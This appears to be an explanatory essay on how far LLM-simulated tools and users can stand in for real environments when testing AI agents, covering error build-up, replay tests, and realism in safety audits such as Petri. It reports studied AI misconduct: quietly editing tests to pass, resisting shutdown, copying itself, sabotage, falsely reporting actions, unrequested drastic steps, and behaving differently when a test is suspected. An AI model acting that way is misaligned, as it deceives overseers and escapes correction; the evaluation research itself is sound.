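Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a run of *k* steps contains no errors is then

P(no errors) = p^k

Ding and Wang apply this formula to a six-step purchase, in which an agent finds suppliers, compares them, asks about customisation, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. They write about unreliable real services, but the same arithmetic applies to a simulator.

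| Accuracy per step | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 11% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

For nine out of ten 20-step runs to be free of errors, the simulator would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more runs free of errors. If a simulator is always right in half of its sessions and right 80% of the time in the other half, its average accuracy is 90%, and 63% of its six-step runs are free of errors. That figure would be 53% if every step in every session had the same 90% chance of being right.

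Retries also help in theory. With *r* independent attempts at each step, the chance of getting a step right rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^r, so two attempts at 90% give 99%. But an agent retries only when it notices a failure, and a false "Refund of £40 accepted" gives it no reason to. If the simulator wrongly refuses a valid order, that refusal is in the history when the agent tries again, so the second answer is hardly independent of the first.

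The *p* in the formula should be the simulator's accuracy at a step when everything before that step was correct, because the first error already spoils the run. Benchmarks that give the simulator the real history and test its next answer measure this accuracy, but only for the kinds of history they contain. A simulator that is 99% accurate on a careful agent's sessions may be much less accurate with a clumsy agent.

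### A bound on the difference in pass rates

The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, which doesn't suit a service that behaves randomly. A more general result uses total variation distance, the largest difference between two sources in the probability of the same event. If the real payment service declines 10% of refunds, the simulated one declines 4%, and they are otherwise identical, the distance is 0.06.

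Suppose that after any history and any action, the simulated transition (the new state together with what the agent sees) is within distance *e* of the real one. The same agent takes *H* steps, and the same grader scores the result. The pass rates in the two environments can be compared by replacing one step at a time:

1. Start with a run in which every step is real.
2. Let the simulator supply only the last step. Everything before it is unchanged, so the probability of a pass can move by at most *e*.
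3. Let the simulator supply the last two steps. Compared with the previous version, only the second-to-last step is different, so the pass rate moves by at most another *e*.
4. Continue until the simulator supplies all *H* steps.

The total difference is therefore limited:

|simulated pass rate − real pass rate| ≤ H × e

With *e* at 0.01, a 20-step test can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

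This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 for reinforcement learning. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a similar version by adding up the one-step errors along the agent's runs in the real environment, so errors in situations the agent never reaches don't count.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that adding up the errors exaggerates the danger. With *e* at 0.05 and 40 steps, the sum allows a difference of 200 percentage points, which is impossible. The mistake is to charge the full *e* at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, meaning the probability that the real and simulated distributions have in common. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − *e* of it, so

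difference in pass rates ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ H × e

In the 40-step example, the limit falls to 87 points. If the real service has only one correct answer at each step, *e* is the simulator's error rate, 1 − *p*, and the middle expression becomes the chance of at least one error in the run.

Lobel and Parr prove that no tighter limit is possible without more information about the errors. Their proof uses an example in which the approximate environment has a small chance at each step of entering a bad state it never leaves. A simulator that sometimes permanently lost the kettle order would behave this way.

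### Errors that change nothing

Most errors are less harmful than losing the order. If the simulator gets the customer's loyalty points wrong and nothing later depends on them, the test result is the same. The agent may also recheck a doubtful fact and get the right answer. Neither formula accounts for these cases, so both can greatly overstate the harm.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, show that the size of an error is a poor predictor of its effect. They took pages from WebShop, a test in which an agent searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a description. From some pages they removed products the agent didn't need, and from others the product it was about to choose. They then scored how close each altered page was to the original.

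| Measure of closeness | Irrelevant products removed | Needed product removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Effect on the agent's next action | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The harmful change scores as smaller on the first two measures because it removes less text. The third measure compares the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the recorded next action on each page. That probability becomes very low when the needed product is missing.

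Training a simulator to match the real text can improve parts of its output that don't affect whether a run goes wrong. A tester also can't use a text-accuracy score to predict how many runs will go wrong.

### Replaying the actions in the real environment

A replay test is the direct way to find out whether errors build up over a long task. The agent first does the task in the simulated environment. The tester then runs the same actions in the real one and checks whether the task still succeeds.

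Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this test for language-model simulators in *From Word to World*. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion parameters, to simulate four text environments: a household (ALFWorld), a science lab (SciWorld), an adventure game (TextWorld) and the shop in WebShop. The training data came from GPT-4o's sessions, 40,000 for each of the first three and 70,000 for the shop. Seven models then worked as agents on about 200 new tasks per environment. From the results, the researchers calculated a consistency ratio:

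CR = success rate on replay / success rate when the agent works in the real environment

The table gives averages over the seven agents.

| | Household | Science lab | Adventure game | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's answers that match exactly | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |
| Success in the real environment | 61.5% | 45.4% | 99.5% | 30.2% |
| Success in the simulation | 58.2% | 42.1% | 99.9% | 21.8% |
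| Success on replay | 59.2% | 41.1% | 91.6% | 20.1% |
| Consistency ratio | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

In the three environments with fixed rules, most of the success remains after the replay. Multiplying per-step accuracy over a whole run can give too pessimistic an estimate. In the adventure game, 70.6% accuracy per step would leave only 3% of ten-step runs free of errors, yet the ratio is 0.92. Many of those errors are different wordings of the same fact, which exact matching counts as wrong.

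The ratio's denominator is the agent's real success rate, so the ratio can exceed 1, although *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes it as the share of simulated successes that also succeed in reality. In the science lab, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.4% of tasks when it worked there directly and on 46.3% when its simulated actions were replayed there.

The consistency ratio can also hide disagreement about individual tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore measure what share of the tasks an agent passes in the real environment it also passes on replay. In their test of the same trained simulator, GPT-5 passed 78 of 200 tasks in the real shop and 71 on replay, a consistency ratio of 0.91. It passed only about 57 tasks in both, which gives 0.73 by the stricter measure. Some of this mismatch may be ordinary variation, since GPT-5 might not pass the same 78 tasks twice in the real shop either.

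The shop's low ratio is less certain than it looks. For GPT-4o, Li, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 0.56, while Huang and colleagues, who set the temperature to zero, found 0.92. The success rates on replay were nearly the same, at 16.5% and 17.5%. The second ratio was higher mainly because GPT-4o succeeded less often in the real shop, at 19.0% compared with 29.4% in the first study.

A replay is also stricter than real use, because the agent can't react. If the real environment rejects an action that the simulator accepted, the replay continues with the next action, whereas a working agent would see the error and could try something else. In the adventure game, for example, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 97% of tasks in the real game and 100% in the simulation, but only 69% when its simulated actions were replayed in the real game. The simulated score was close to the real one, even though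 nearly a third of the simulated runs depended on responses the real game wouldn't have given.

### Weak agents and false successes

GPT-4o-mini did badly in other environments too, with a ratio of 0.70 in the science lab and 0.16 in the shop. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that weaker agents take pointless actions that lead to situations GPT-4o's sessions never covered. This fits the theory, in which only errors along the agent's own path matter.

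The obvious remedy is to train the simulator on sessions from several agents. In the science lab, the researchers compared training on 4,000 sessions from GPT-4o with training on 4,000 from a mixture of four models. With the mixture, the average ratio for the four agents outside it rose from 0.83 to 0.91. The ratio for one of these, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but that is a gain of only about eight tasks because it seldom succeeded in the lab. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which contributed sessions to the mixture, fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

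Huang and colleagues found a more worrying result with even weaker agents. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, passed none of the 200 adventure-game tasks in the real environment but 85 in the simulation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters passed 7 in the real environment and 75 in the simulation, while GPT-5 passed all 200 in both. The simulator had made the game too easy, which raised only the weak agents' scores.

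The simulated scores still put agents in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.85 in the game and 0.95 in the shop, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A tester could more safely use such a simulator to choose between two agents than to decide whether either is good enough to release.

Huang and colleagues then trained the simulator further, rewarding answers that made the recorded next action as likely, by the reference model's estimate, as the real environment's answer did. This cut false successes from 85 to 19 for the smallest agent and from 69 to 34 for the other. They still recommend a replay in the real environment before anyone uses a simulated score to decide on deployment.

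### Starting from real observations

The shop simulator's main problem was the search page. A search for a blue short-sleeved shirt returns particular products at particular prices, which a model can't work out from any rule. The simulator has to invent a list, and the item the agent picks from it may not exist on replay.

Li, Wang and colleagues fixed this by starting the simulation with real search results, which raised GPT-4o's ratio in the shop from 0.56 to nearly 1. With a real list of products, the simulator could handle the remaining steps, such as opening a product page, choosing a size and buying, because they depend mostly on what is already on the screen. The result covers a single agent, but it suggests that much of the apparent build-up of errors comes from one missing piece of information at the start.

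The household and science-lab simulators had a similar advantage from the start, because their prompts described the initial state, including things hidden from the agent, such as the mug inside a closed cabinet. This information partly explains their high ratios, but it can be wrong. In the researchers' printed example for the science lab, the kitchen and living room entries both contain the description of the bathroom.

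For the refund test, the tester would copy the real order, delivery date and policy into the simulator's prompt before the run. That requires access to the real records. If the agent searches halfway through the run for a fact that wasn't copied, the simulator needs another real result or has to invent one.

### One step ahead and a whole procedure

Sometimes the simulator lacks knowledge of how a system works. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first task, each model saw a web page and an action, and chose which of two pages came next. The wrong option was the most similar page from the same session. The models chose correctly 77% to 86% of the time.

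In the second task, the models had to write a full plan for a job on a website or in a desktop program. A language model compared each plan with a tutorial, checking that the buttons existed and that the steps came in a workable order. Between 50% and 65% of the plans passed. When the models could first retrieve tutorials, 85% to 95% passed.

Errors building up may explain the drop from the first task to the second, but the tasks differ in more than length. Picking one of two pages is easier than writing a plan from scratch, and guessing would get half of the first task right. The improvement with tutorials suggests that the models mostly lacked specific knowledge, such as which menu contains a command. However, the judge's reference procedures also came from tutorials, so retrieval may have given the models something close to the answers. The samples were also small, with 100 cases for the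 first task and 40 for the second.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that errors accumulate, because it measures success in the real environment. Before each action, an agent predicted the outcomes of several options and took the most promising one. WebDreamer, which predicts without tutorials, succeeded more often when it predicted two steps ahead, but its success rate fell when it predicted further. Mei and colleagues' method, which uses tutorials, improved up to about three steps before it also declined. The two methods also rank the predicted outcomes differently, so the tutorials may not explain the whole difference.

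### Keeping a state between steps

Real observations and tutorials give a simulator facts it didn't have, but it must also track what the agent has changed. If an agent deletes a file, the terminal may print nothing, but the simulator still has to return an error when the agent tries to open that file ten steps later.

Trace2Env, the worldbook method from Long and colleagues, saves such changes in a separate record of the current run's state. At each step:

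1. The program gathers the current state and the parts of the worldbook that seem relevant to the action.
2. The simulator can look up more, then proposes an answer for the agent and a list of changes to the state.
3. The program applies those changes to a copy of the state. It checks that each one affects a field that exists and may change, has the right type of value and breaks no known rule.
4. If the changes pass, the program saves them and sends the answer to the agent.

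The simulator treats a fact missing from the state as unknown rather than false. This matters because logs seldom record everything an environment contains.

In the settings that Long and colleagues used, the program discards changes that fail the check but still sends the agent the proposed answer. The refund agent could therefore read that its refund had gone through when the state contained no refund. A stricter setting records a failure instead.

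Long and colleagues ran the replay test on 100 household tasks and 40 science-lab tasks. They compared Trace2Env with plain prompting, in which a language model gets a description of the environment and the history so far.

| Environment | Simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Plain prompting | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
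| Household | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| Science lab | Plain prompting | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
| Science lab | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

In the household environment, plain prompting produced a simulated score four points from the real one, and Trace2Env produced one five points away. A tester who compared only the scores would have slightly preferred plain prompting, even though its runs almost never worked on replay.

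For example, in one household task the agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. It used a form of the "put" command that the real game doesn't accept. The game would have returned "Nothing happens" and left the box in the agent's hands, but the plain simulator reported that the box was on the table. The agent then fetched the second box and used "put" again, and the simulator reported success. When the actions were replayed in the real game, the agent was still holding the first box, so it couldn't pick up the second, and the task failed.

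With Trace2Env, the same command had no effect. The agent checked what it was carrying, found that it still had the box, and asked for help. The help text listed the correct command, "move", which the agent used to finish the task. Those actions also worked in the real game.

Each of the plain simulator's answers in this run followed from the earlier ones, so a check for contradictions would have found none. The case may also explain why replay success fell as low as 3%. Most household tasks end with the agent putting something somewhere, so a simulator that always accepts the wrong command could spoil nearly all of them. Here p^k misleads in the other direction, by overestimating success, because a mistake that looks rare can occur at the one step every task needs. The agent was capable of the tasks, since it succeeded on 93% when it received error messages from the real game.

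The household result is large enough to trust. The science-lab result is weaker because the gap between 45% and 60% is only six tasks. Trace2Env's household ratio is close to the trained Qwen simulator's 0.96, although its worldbook came from 40 recorded sessions instead of 40,000. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents and simulators.

The replay test compared plain prompting with the complete system, so it can't show which part made the difference. Long and colleagues removed parts one at a time in a different test, which scored single terminal answers from 0 to 100. Removing the saved state lowered the score by about one point, which could be due to chance. But that test supplied the real history at every step, so the saved state was little needed. A replay test without the saved state would be more informative.

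Trace2Env also cost more than plain prompting in the terminal test. It made five model calls per answer, for a total of about $0.19, while plain prompting made one call for about $0.04. At those prices, a 30-step run would cost about $5.60 with Trace2Env and $1.20 with plain prompting.

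## Whether simulated tools change how the tested model behaves

A replay test shows whether an agent's actions would have worked in the real environment, but not whether the agent would have chosen them there. That matters most when a test measures conduct. Suppose a tester arranges for the refund agent to refund the kettle twice, to see whether it admits the mistake to the shop. If the simulated order page gives one delivery date at step 4 and another at step 9, the agent may conclude that the shop is fake and own up because it expects someone to be checking, even though it might have kept quiet in a real shop.

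Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Simulated tools can cause it in ways that are hard to predict, because a tool may return a plausible message when the underlying state is wrong, and the error may not lead to a visible contradiction until many steps later.

### How Petri builds a test

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a language model to build almost the whole test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how such a test, called an audit, works:

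1. The tester writes a seed instruction, which names the behaviour to look for and sketches a situation.
2. A language model called the auditor turns this into a system prompt (the target's standing instructions), a set of tools and a first message from a user.
3. The target replies or calls a tool. No software runs. The auditor writes what the tool would have returned and goes on playing the user.
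4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of misconduct, and for signs that the target suspected a test.

The auditor therefore acts as the simulator while trying to draw out misconduct. AI developers run Petri audits before releasing a model and publish the findings in system cards, the reports that accompany a release.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between clues in the task and clues in the environment that suggest the target is being tested. A task can look like a test because it gives the target unusual authority or access to secrets, but removing those features would often remove the temptation the test is about. Environment clues include implausible users, obviously planted temptations and tool results that contradict one another. In one Petri audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came close to the truth when it raised the possibility that something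 was intercepting its command and returning a fake failure.

Anthropic tried two ways to reduce evaluation awareness in Petri 2.0. A second model checked each of the auditor's actions and asked for a rewrite if the action looked implausible, and the researchers added concrete detail to the seed instructions so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two together cut it by a median of 47.3%. The checker alone cut it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

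Rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models tested, but several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read those transcripts and found that this was probably because some models missed the temptation, rather than because they behaved better. The revised audits often introduced the temptation later and surrounded it with ordinary material. Later studies have the same difficulty, because changes that make a test more realistic tend to change what it tests.

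### Measuring realism

Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for awareness, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The realism win rate avoids this problem. A judge model is given one test transcript and one real transcript and asked which is real, and the win rate is how often it picks the test transcript. A judge that can't tell them apart picks it 50% of the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this measure as closer to an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think of it unprompted.

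The win rate, which is how often the judge mistakes the invented transcript for the real one, depends heavily on the judge. In one set of ordinary Petri audits, where each target model judged its own transcripts, the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest of the three models), 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. A high win rate can therefore result from a weak judge instead of a realistic test.

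The order of the transcripts also affects which one a judge chooses. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon found that Sonnet 4.5 chose the test transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when that transcript came second, and Opus 4.5 did so 7 to 9 points more often. When the same judges scored each transcript separately, no test transcript scored higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. But when they compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the win rates were 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

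Menon used only ten test transcripts and ten real ones, but I would still not compare win rates from studies with different judges. Win rates are more useful for comparing two versions of a test under the same judge.

### Real prompts, tool definitions and code

An auditor that has to invent a whole software project tends to make it too tidy. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which it could copy or adapt. The auditor still supplied the results of the target's tool calls, but it could use real files to do so.

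The experiment covered five situations in which a coding agent might cheat. In each, the agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test contained a condition that no code could meet. The agent could honestly tell the user about the problem or cheat by quietly changing the test. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge, with ten audits for each situation. The real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the target mentioned being in a test less often, but its rate of cheating did not change significantly.

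This is some evidence that a more realistic environment doesn't always change a model's behaviour, but the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. If the agent cheated in 30% of audits without the real material and 50% with it, comparing 50 audits of each kind would miss the difference nearly half the time. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic version, though with wide error bars. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test, and the win rate of 32.8% is still well short of 50%.

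With real files and prompts, the judge complained much less often that a transcript was "too clean", but slightly more often that simulated tool results were inconsistent. Kissane and colleagues think the complaints about inconsistency rose because the richer projects were harder for the auditor to keep track of.

Some scenarios look like tests no matter how the tools behave. In one, the target learns that a new version is about to replace it and has a chance to block its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero even with the real material. Rewriting the scenario to make it more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Sonnet 4.5 was suspicious even of real conversations when they involved harmful requests.

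*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar limit for conversations. More natural opening messages raised the win rate of the first message from 23% to 47% but didn't improve the win rate of whole audits. The judge still objected to the harmful subject matter and to stories that unfolded too neatly.

### A real scaffold with simulated results

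A coding agent normally runs inside a program called a scaffold, which gives the model its system prompt and tools and inserts reminders while the model works. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a version of Petri, called DISH, that runs the target inside the actual Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI scaffold. The target receives the same instructions and tool definitions as in ordinary use. The auditor intercepts the target's tool calls and writes the results, except for planning and bookkeeping tools, which run normally.

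DISH removes mistakes in the prompt and the tool definitions but keeps those in simulated results. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested it on 24 coding scenarios, half of which were rewordings of the other half. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose by only one or two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

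Stated awareness hardly changed for any of the five models. Misconduct scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose slightly for most of them and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The largest increase was for Gemini, from 0.31 to 0.41.

Most of these scenarios involved high stakes, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, so the task itself could have revealed that it was a test. To rule that out, Ahlqvist and colleagues used genuine tasks. They began audits with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. No single method, including DISH, reached a win rate of 20% for either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Something in the simulation still made these audits distinguishable from real sessions, whether the tool results, the user's later messages or the way the session developed.

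Meridian Labs says behaviour under DISH is closer to what the deployed agent would do. That is plausible, since the agent gets its usual instructions, but the experiments compare transcripts for realism and don't test whether the agent misbehaves as often in DISH as in real use.

### Revising the auditor's text

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried improving whatever the auditor writes, including tool results. They call the method critique refinement, and it works on one action at a time:

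1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as the output of a command.
2. Another copy of the target model reads the conversation so far and explains what makes the draft look artificial.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. The copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of each action and put each draft through two rounds of revision. The four resulting drafts were then compared in a knockout tournament. The table shows the results for 149 scenarios.

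| Target | Win rate in ordinary Petri | Win rate after revision | Misconduct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Stated awareness fell for all four models, although GPT-5.5 had shown very little to begin with. In another version of the experiment, with more rounds of revision and a different auditor, the average misconduct score rose from 10 to 18 out of 100 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 23 to 36 for Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.7's rose from 14 to 16, which was within the noise.

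The Claude models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test, but the revisions also changed the scenarios. For every target, the audits became longer, more gradual and less blunt.

In an ordinary audit, a shop's manager might order the refund agent to deny every valid claim and stop asking questions. In a more realistic version, the manager might ask it to hold a few refunds until after the end of the month. An agent that refuses the first order may go along with the second. Ahlqvist and colleagues found this pattern in Sonnet 4.6, which often accepted harmful requests inside routine work after it had noted the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often flattered users who pushed back, and in long tasks it sometimes reported actions it hadn't taken.

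GPT-5.5's misconduct in ordinary audits came largely from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and had no one to contact. The revised audits never combined those conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels instead. It had also complied with more of the blunt harmful requests than the other models, and the revisions removed many of those requests.

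Revision can also pull an audit away from its purpose. For GPT-5.5, the score for following the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 because only about 9% of its own critiques took the test's specific aim into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. This drift doesn't fully explain the drop in GPT-5.5's misconduct score, which also fell in audits that followed their instructions.

Another weakness is that copies of the target both choose the revisions and judge the final win rate, so part of the gain may come from fitting that model's preferences. The win rate still improved in early experiments with other judges. A model could in principle use its role as critic to make the test easier for itself, but Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of that.

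They also compared critique refinement with longer audits that tried several approaches and used a similar amount of computing. The worst behaviour found in the longer audits was more serious, but those audits were less realistic. A tester who only wants to discover what a model might do could reasonably choose the longer audits, while one who suspects that the model behaves well only in tests has more reason to prioritise realism.

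Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, an auditing system for Gemini agents, whose developers reduced measured sabotage to near zero by making environments more realistic and nudging the agent less. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the earlier sabotage came from the nudges.

### Writing the scenario in advance

An auditor working from a short seed instruction invents a different company, project and set of files in each run. If a target misbehaves in one run and not in the next, the tester can't tell whether chance or the setting caused the difference. A blueprint prepared before the audit reduces this variation. Language models write a story about how misconduct might happen, then turn it into workspace files, a system prompt, a list of tools and a plan for the auditor.

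Researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through 16 scenarios that offered it a chance to sabotage code, five times each with a blueprint and five times each with only a short summary, for a total of 160 audits. Blueprint runs of the same scenario had identical file trees and similar file contents, while the summary-only runs were more like separate audits on a common theme.

None of the audits contained clear sabotage. The target said it was in a test in three of the 80 audits without blueprints and in none of the 80 with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers didn't measure the win rate, so it is unclear how much more realistic the audits became. Many of the suspicious cases without blueprints involved an auditor pushing the target towards sabotage, while those with blueprints more often reflected the target's own choices.

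Even with a blueprint, the auditor has to write tool results as the target works. The blueprint gives the simulator a better starting point and makes runs easier to compare, but it may not cover every action the target takes.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Tests can also start from real situations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often each of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour appeared in the replies. Once the new model was released, they could compare these counts with its behaviour in real use.

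The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The error might have come from the simulated environment or from the older conversations between users and GPT-5.2.

To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations matched real use, so the researchers could attribute any remaining difference to the environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error across the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

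A flawed environment made GPT-5.4 look much better behaved than it was. The researchers suspect that the main fault, which they have since corrected, was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that served real users. The result therefore shows the risk of unrealistic test environments in general more than the risk of invented tool results.

Coding agents are harder to replay, because one session can include hundreds of tool calls to files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, with four aids:

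- **The original session.** If the new model repeats an earlier call, the simulator can return the recorded result, including failures such as a lost connection. This helps less when the new model takes a different route.
- **The code in a container.** The container is an isolated workspace holding the code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run commands there if they need no network or outside service, and return the actual output.
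- **A database of past calls and results.** Examples from other sessions show the simulator what a particular tool's answers look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

These aids turn the simulator into a divided environment. The researchers tested it by showing a judge real histories, each followed by two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

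The near-perfect win rate of 49.5% may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge and the simulator were both built on GPT-5.4. They may share assumptions about what a tool's output looks like, which would lead the judge to overlook the simulator's mistakes. The judge recognised the cruder simulations nearly nine times out of ten, and the researchers kept improving its instructions along with the simulator's, but neither fact shows that GPT-5.5, the model they wanted to test, would be fooled. Using a judge from another developer, or people who know the tools well, would make the result more convincing.

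The figure also can't be compared with Petri's win rates, because Petri's auditor generates a whole session, while OpenAI's simulator continues a real one for a single turn, though that turn may contain many tool calls.

Williams and colleagues compared behaviour more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with the same model and simulated tools. Its rates of misconduct were close to those in the real sessions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the match as "just about, within error bars". This is the best available evidence that simulated tools can leave a model's conduct roughly unchanged, because the model and the starting situations were the same.

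Testing GPT-5.4 is also the easiest case for the simulator, because the model is likely to repeat many of its earlier calls and the simulator can often return a recorded result. GPT-5.5 would probably make more calls that aren't in the record, so the simulator would have to generate more of the results itself.

The simulations predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary compares these agentic forecasts with how GPT-5.5 later behaved when employees used it. The researchers checked forecasts against later traffic only for chat, where the median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the chat simulations were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed by half or more.

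Tests can also miss rare misconduct. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An agent that would sabotage its employer's code once in ten million conversations would probably go unnoticed, however realistic the tools were.

### Comparing different safety benchmarks

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They concluded that environment fidelity systematically affects reported safety, with more faithful environments revealing more unsafe behaviour. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, with ToolEmu, which uses GPT-4 to simulate the tools. OpenAgentSafety's reported rate of unsafe behaviour is 50% to 86% on tasks that put safety at risk, and ToolEmu's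 reported failure rate is 23.9%.

These figures can't isolate the effect of simulated tools, because ToolEmu's 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent it tested and the two benchmarks use different tasks and definitions of failure. Simulation can also exaggerate danger. When people reviewed the failures ToolEmu identified, they confirmed only 68.8% as real-world risks.

Li, Fung and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them in a similar order:

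| Benchmark | What it tests | Environment, as they classify it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Obeying a user's harmful request | Sandbox with artificial tools |
| InjecAgent | Obeying instructions hidden in tool results | Sandbox |
| AgentDojo | Obeying instructions hidden in tool results | Container |
| ODCV-Bench | Breaking rules under pressure to meet a target | Container |

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings and is 1 if they are all identical. Four random rankings would average 0.25, and the four safety rankings scored 0.10. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

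The disagreement between the benchmarks shows that the choice of benchmark matters, which is the main point Li, Fung and colleagues draw from it. It doesn't show that fidelity was the cause. A model that obeys a malicious user may still ignore a malicious web page, even if both tests use the same kind of environment. The benchmarks also differ in their tools and scoring, and none of the four uses a language model to simulate tools.

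The two container benchmarks tended to rank the models in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.53, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If fidelity determined the rankings, the two should roughly agree. InjecAgent adds little evidence either way, because 10 of the 12 models scored zero.

A better experiment would keep the task, model and grader the same and change only the source of the tool results. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) used a similar paired design to test the effect of having tools. Yu gave models the same prompts and rules with and without working tools across 1,500 financial scenarios, and found that access to tools made unsafe behaviour more likely. Both the tools and the financial environment were deterministic, so the experiment doesn't show whether simulating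 tools with a model changes behaviour.

For the refund agent, the tester could run the same double-refund scenario with a working database and with a simulator that starts from the same records, then compare how often the agent hides its mistake. Detecting a small difference would take many runs. If the agent hid the mistake in 10% of runs with one version and 15% with the other, the tester would need nearly 700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

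## How well simulated people stand in for real ones

A tester who runs the double-refund scenario with a working database still needs a customer. People are the hardest part of an environment to simulate with code, because nobody can list everything a customer might say. So a language model often plays the customer even in tests built on executed code, as it does in the safety audits where a model plays both the user and the tools. If that model doesn't behave like a real customer, the agent's score can be wrong even when the database is entirely correct.

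### A computed shop with a simulated customer

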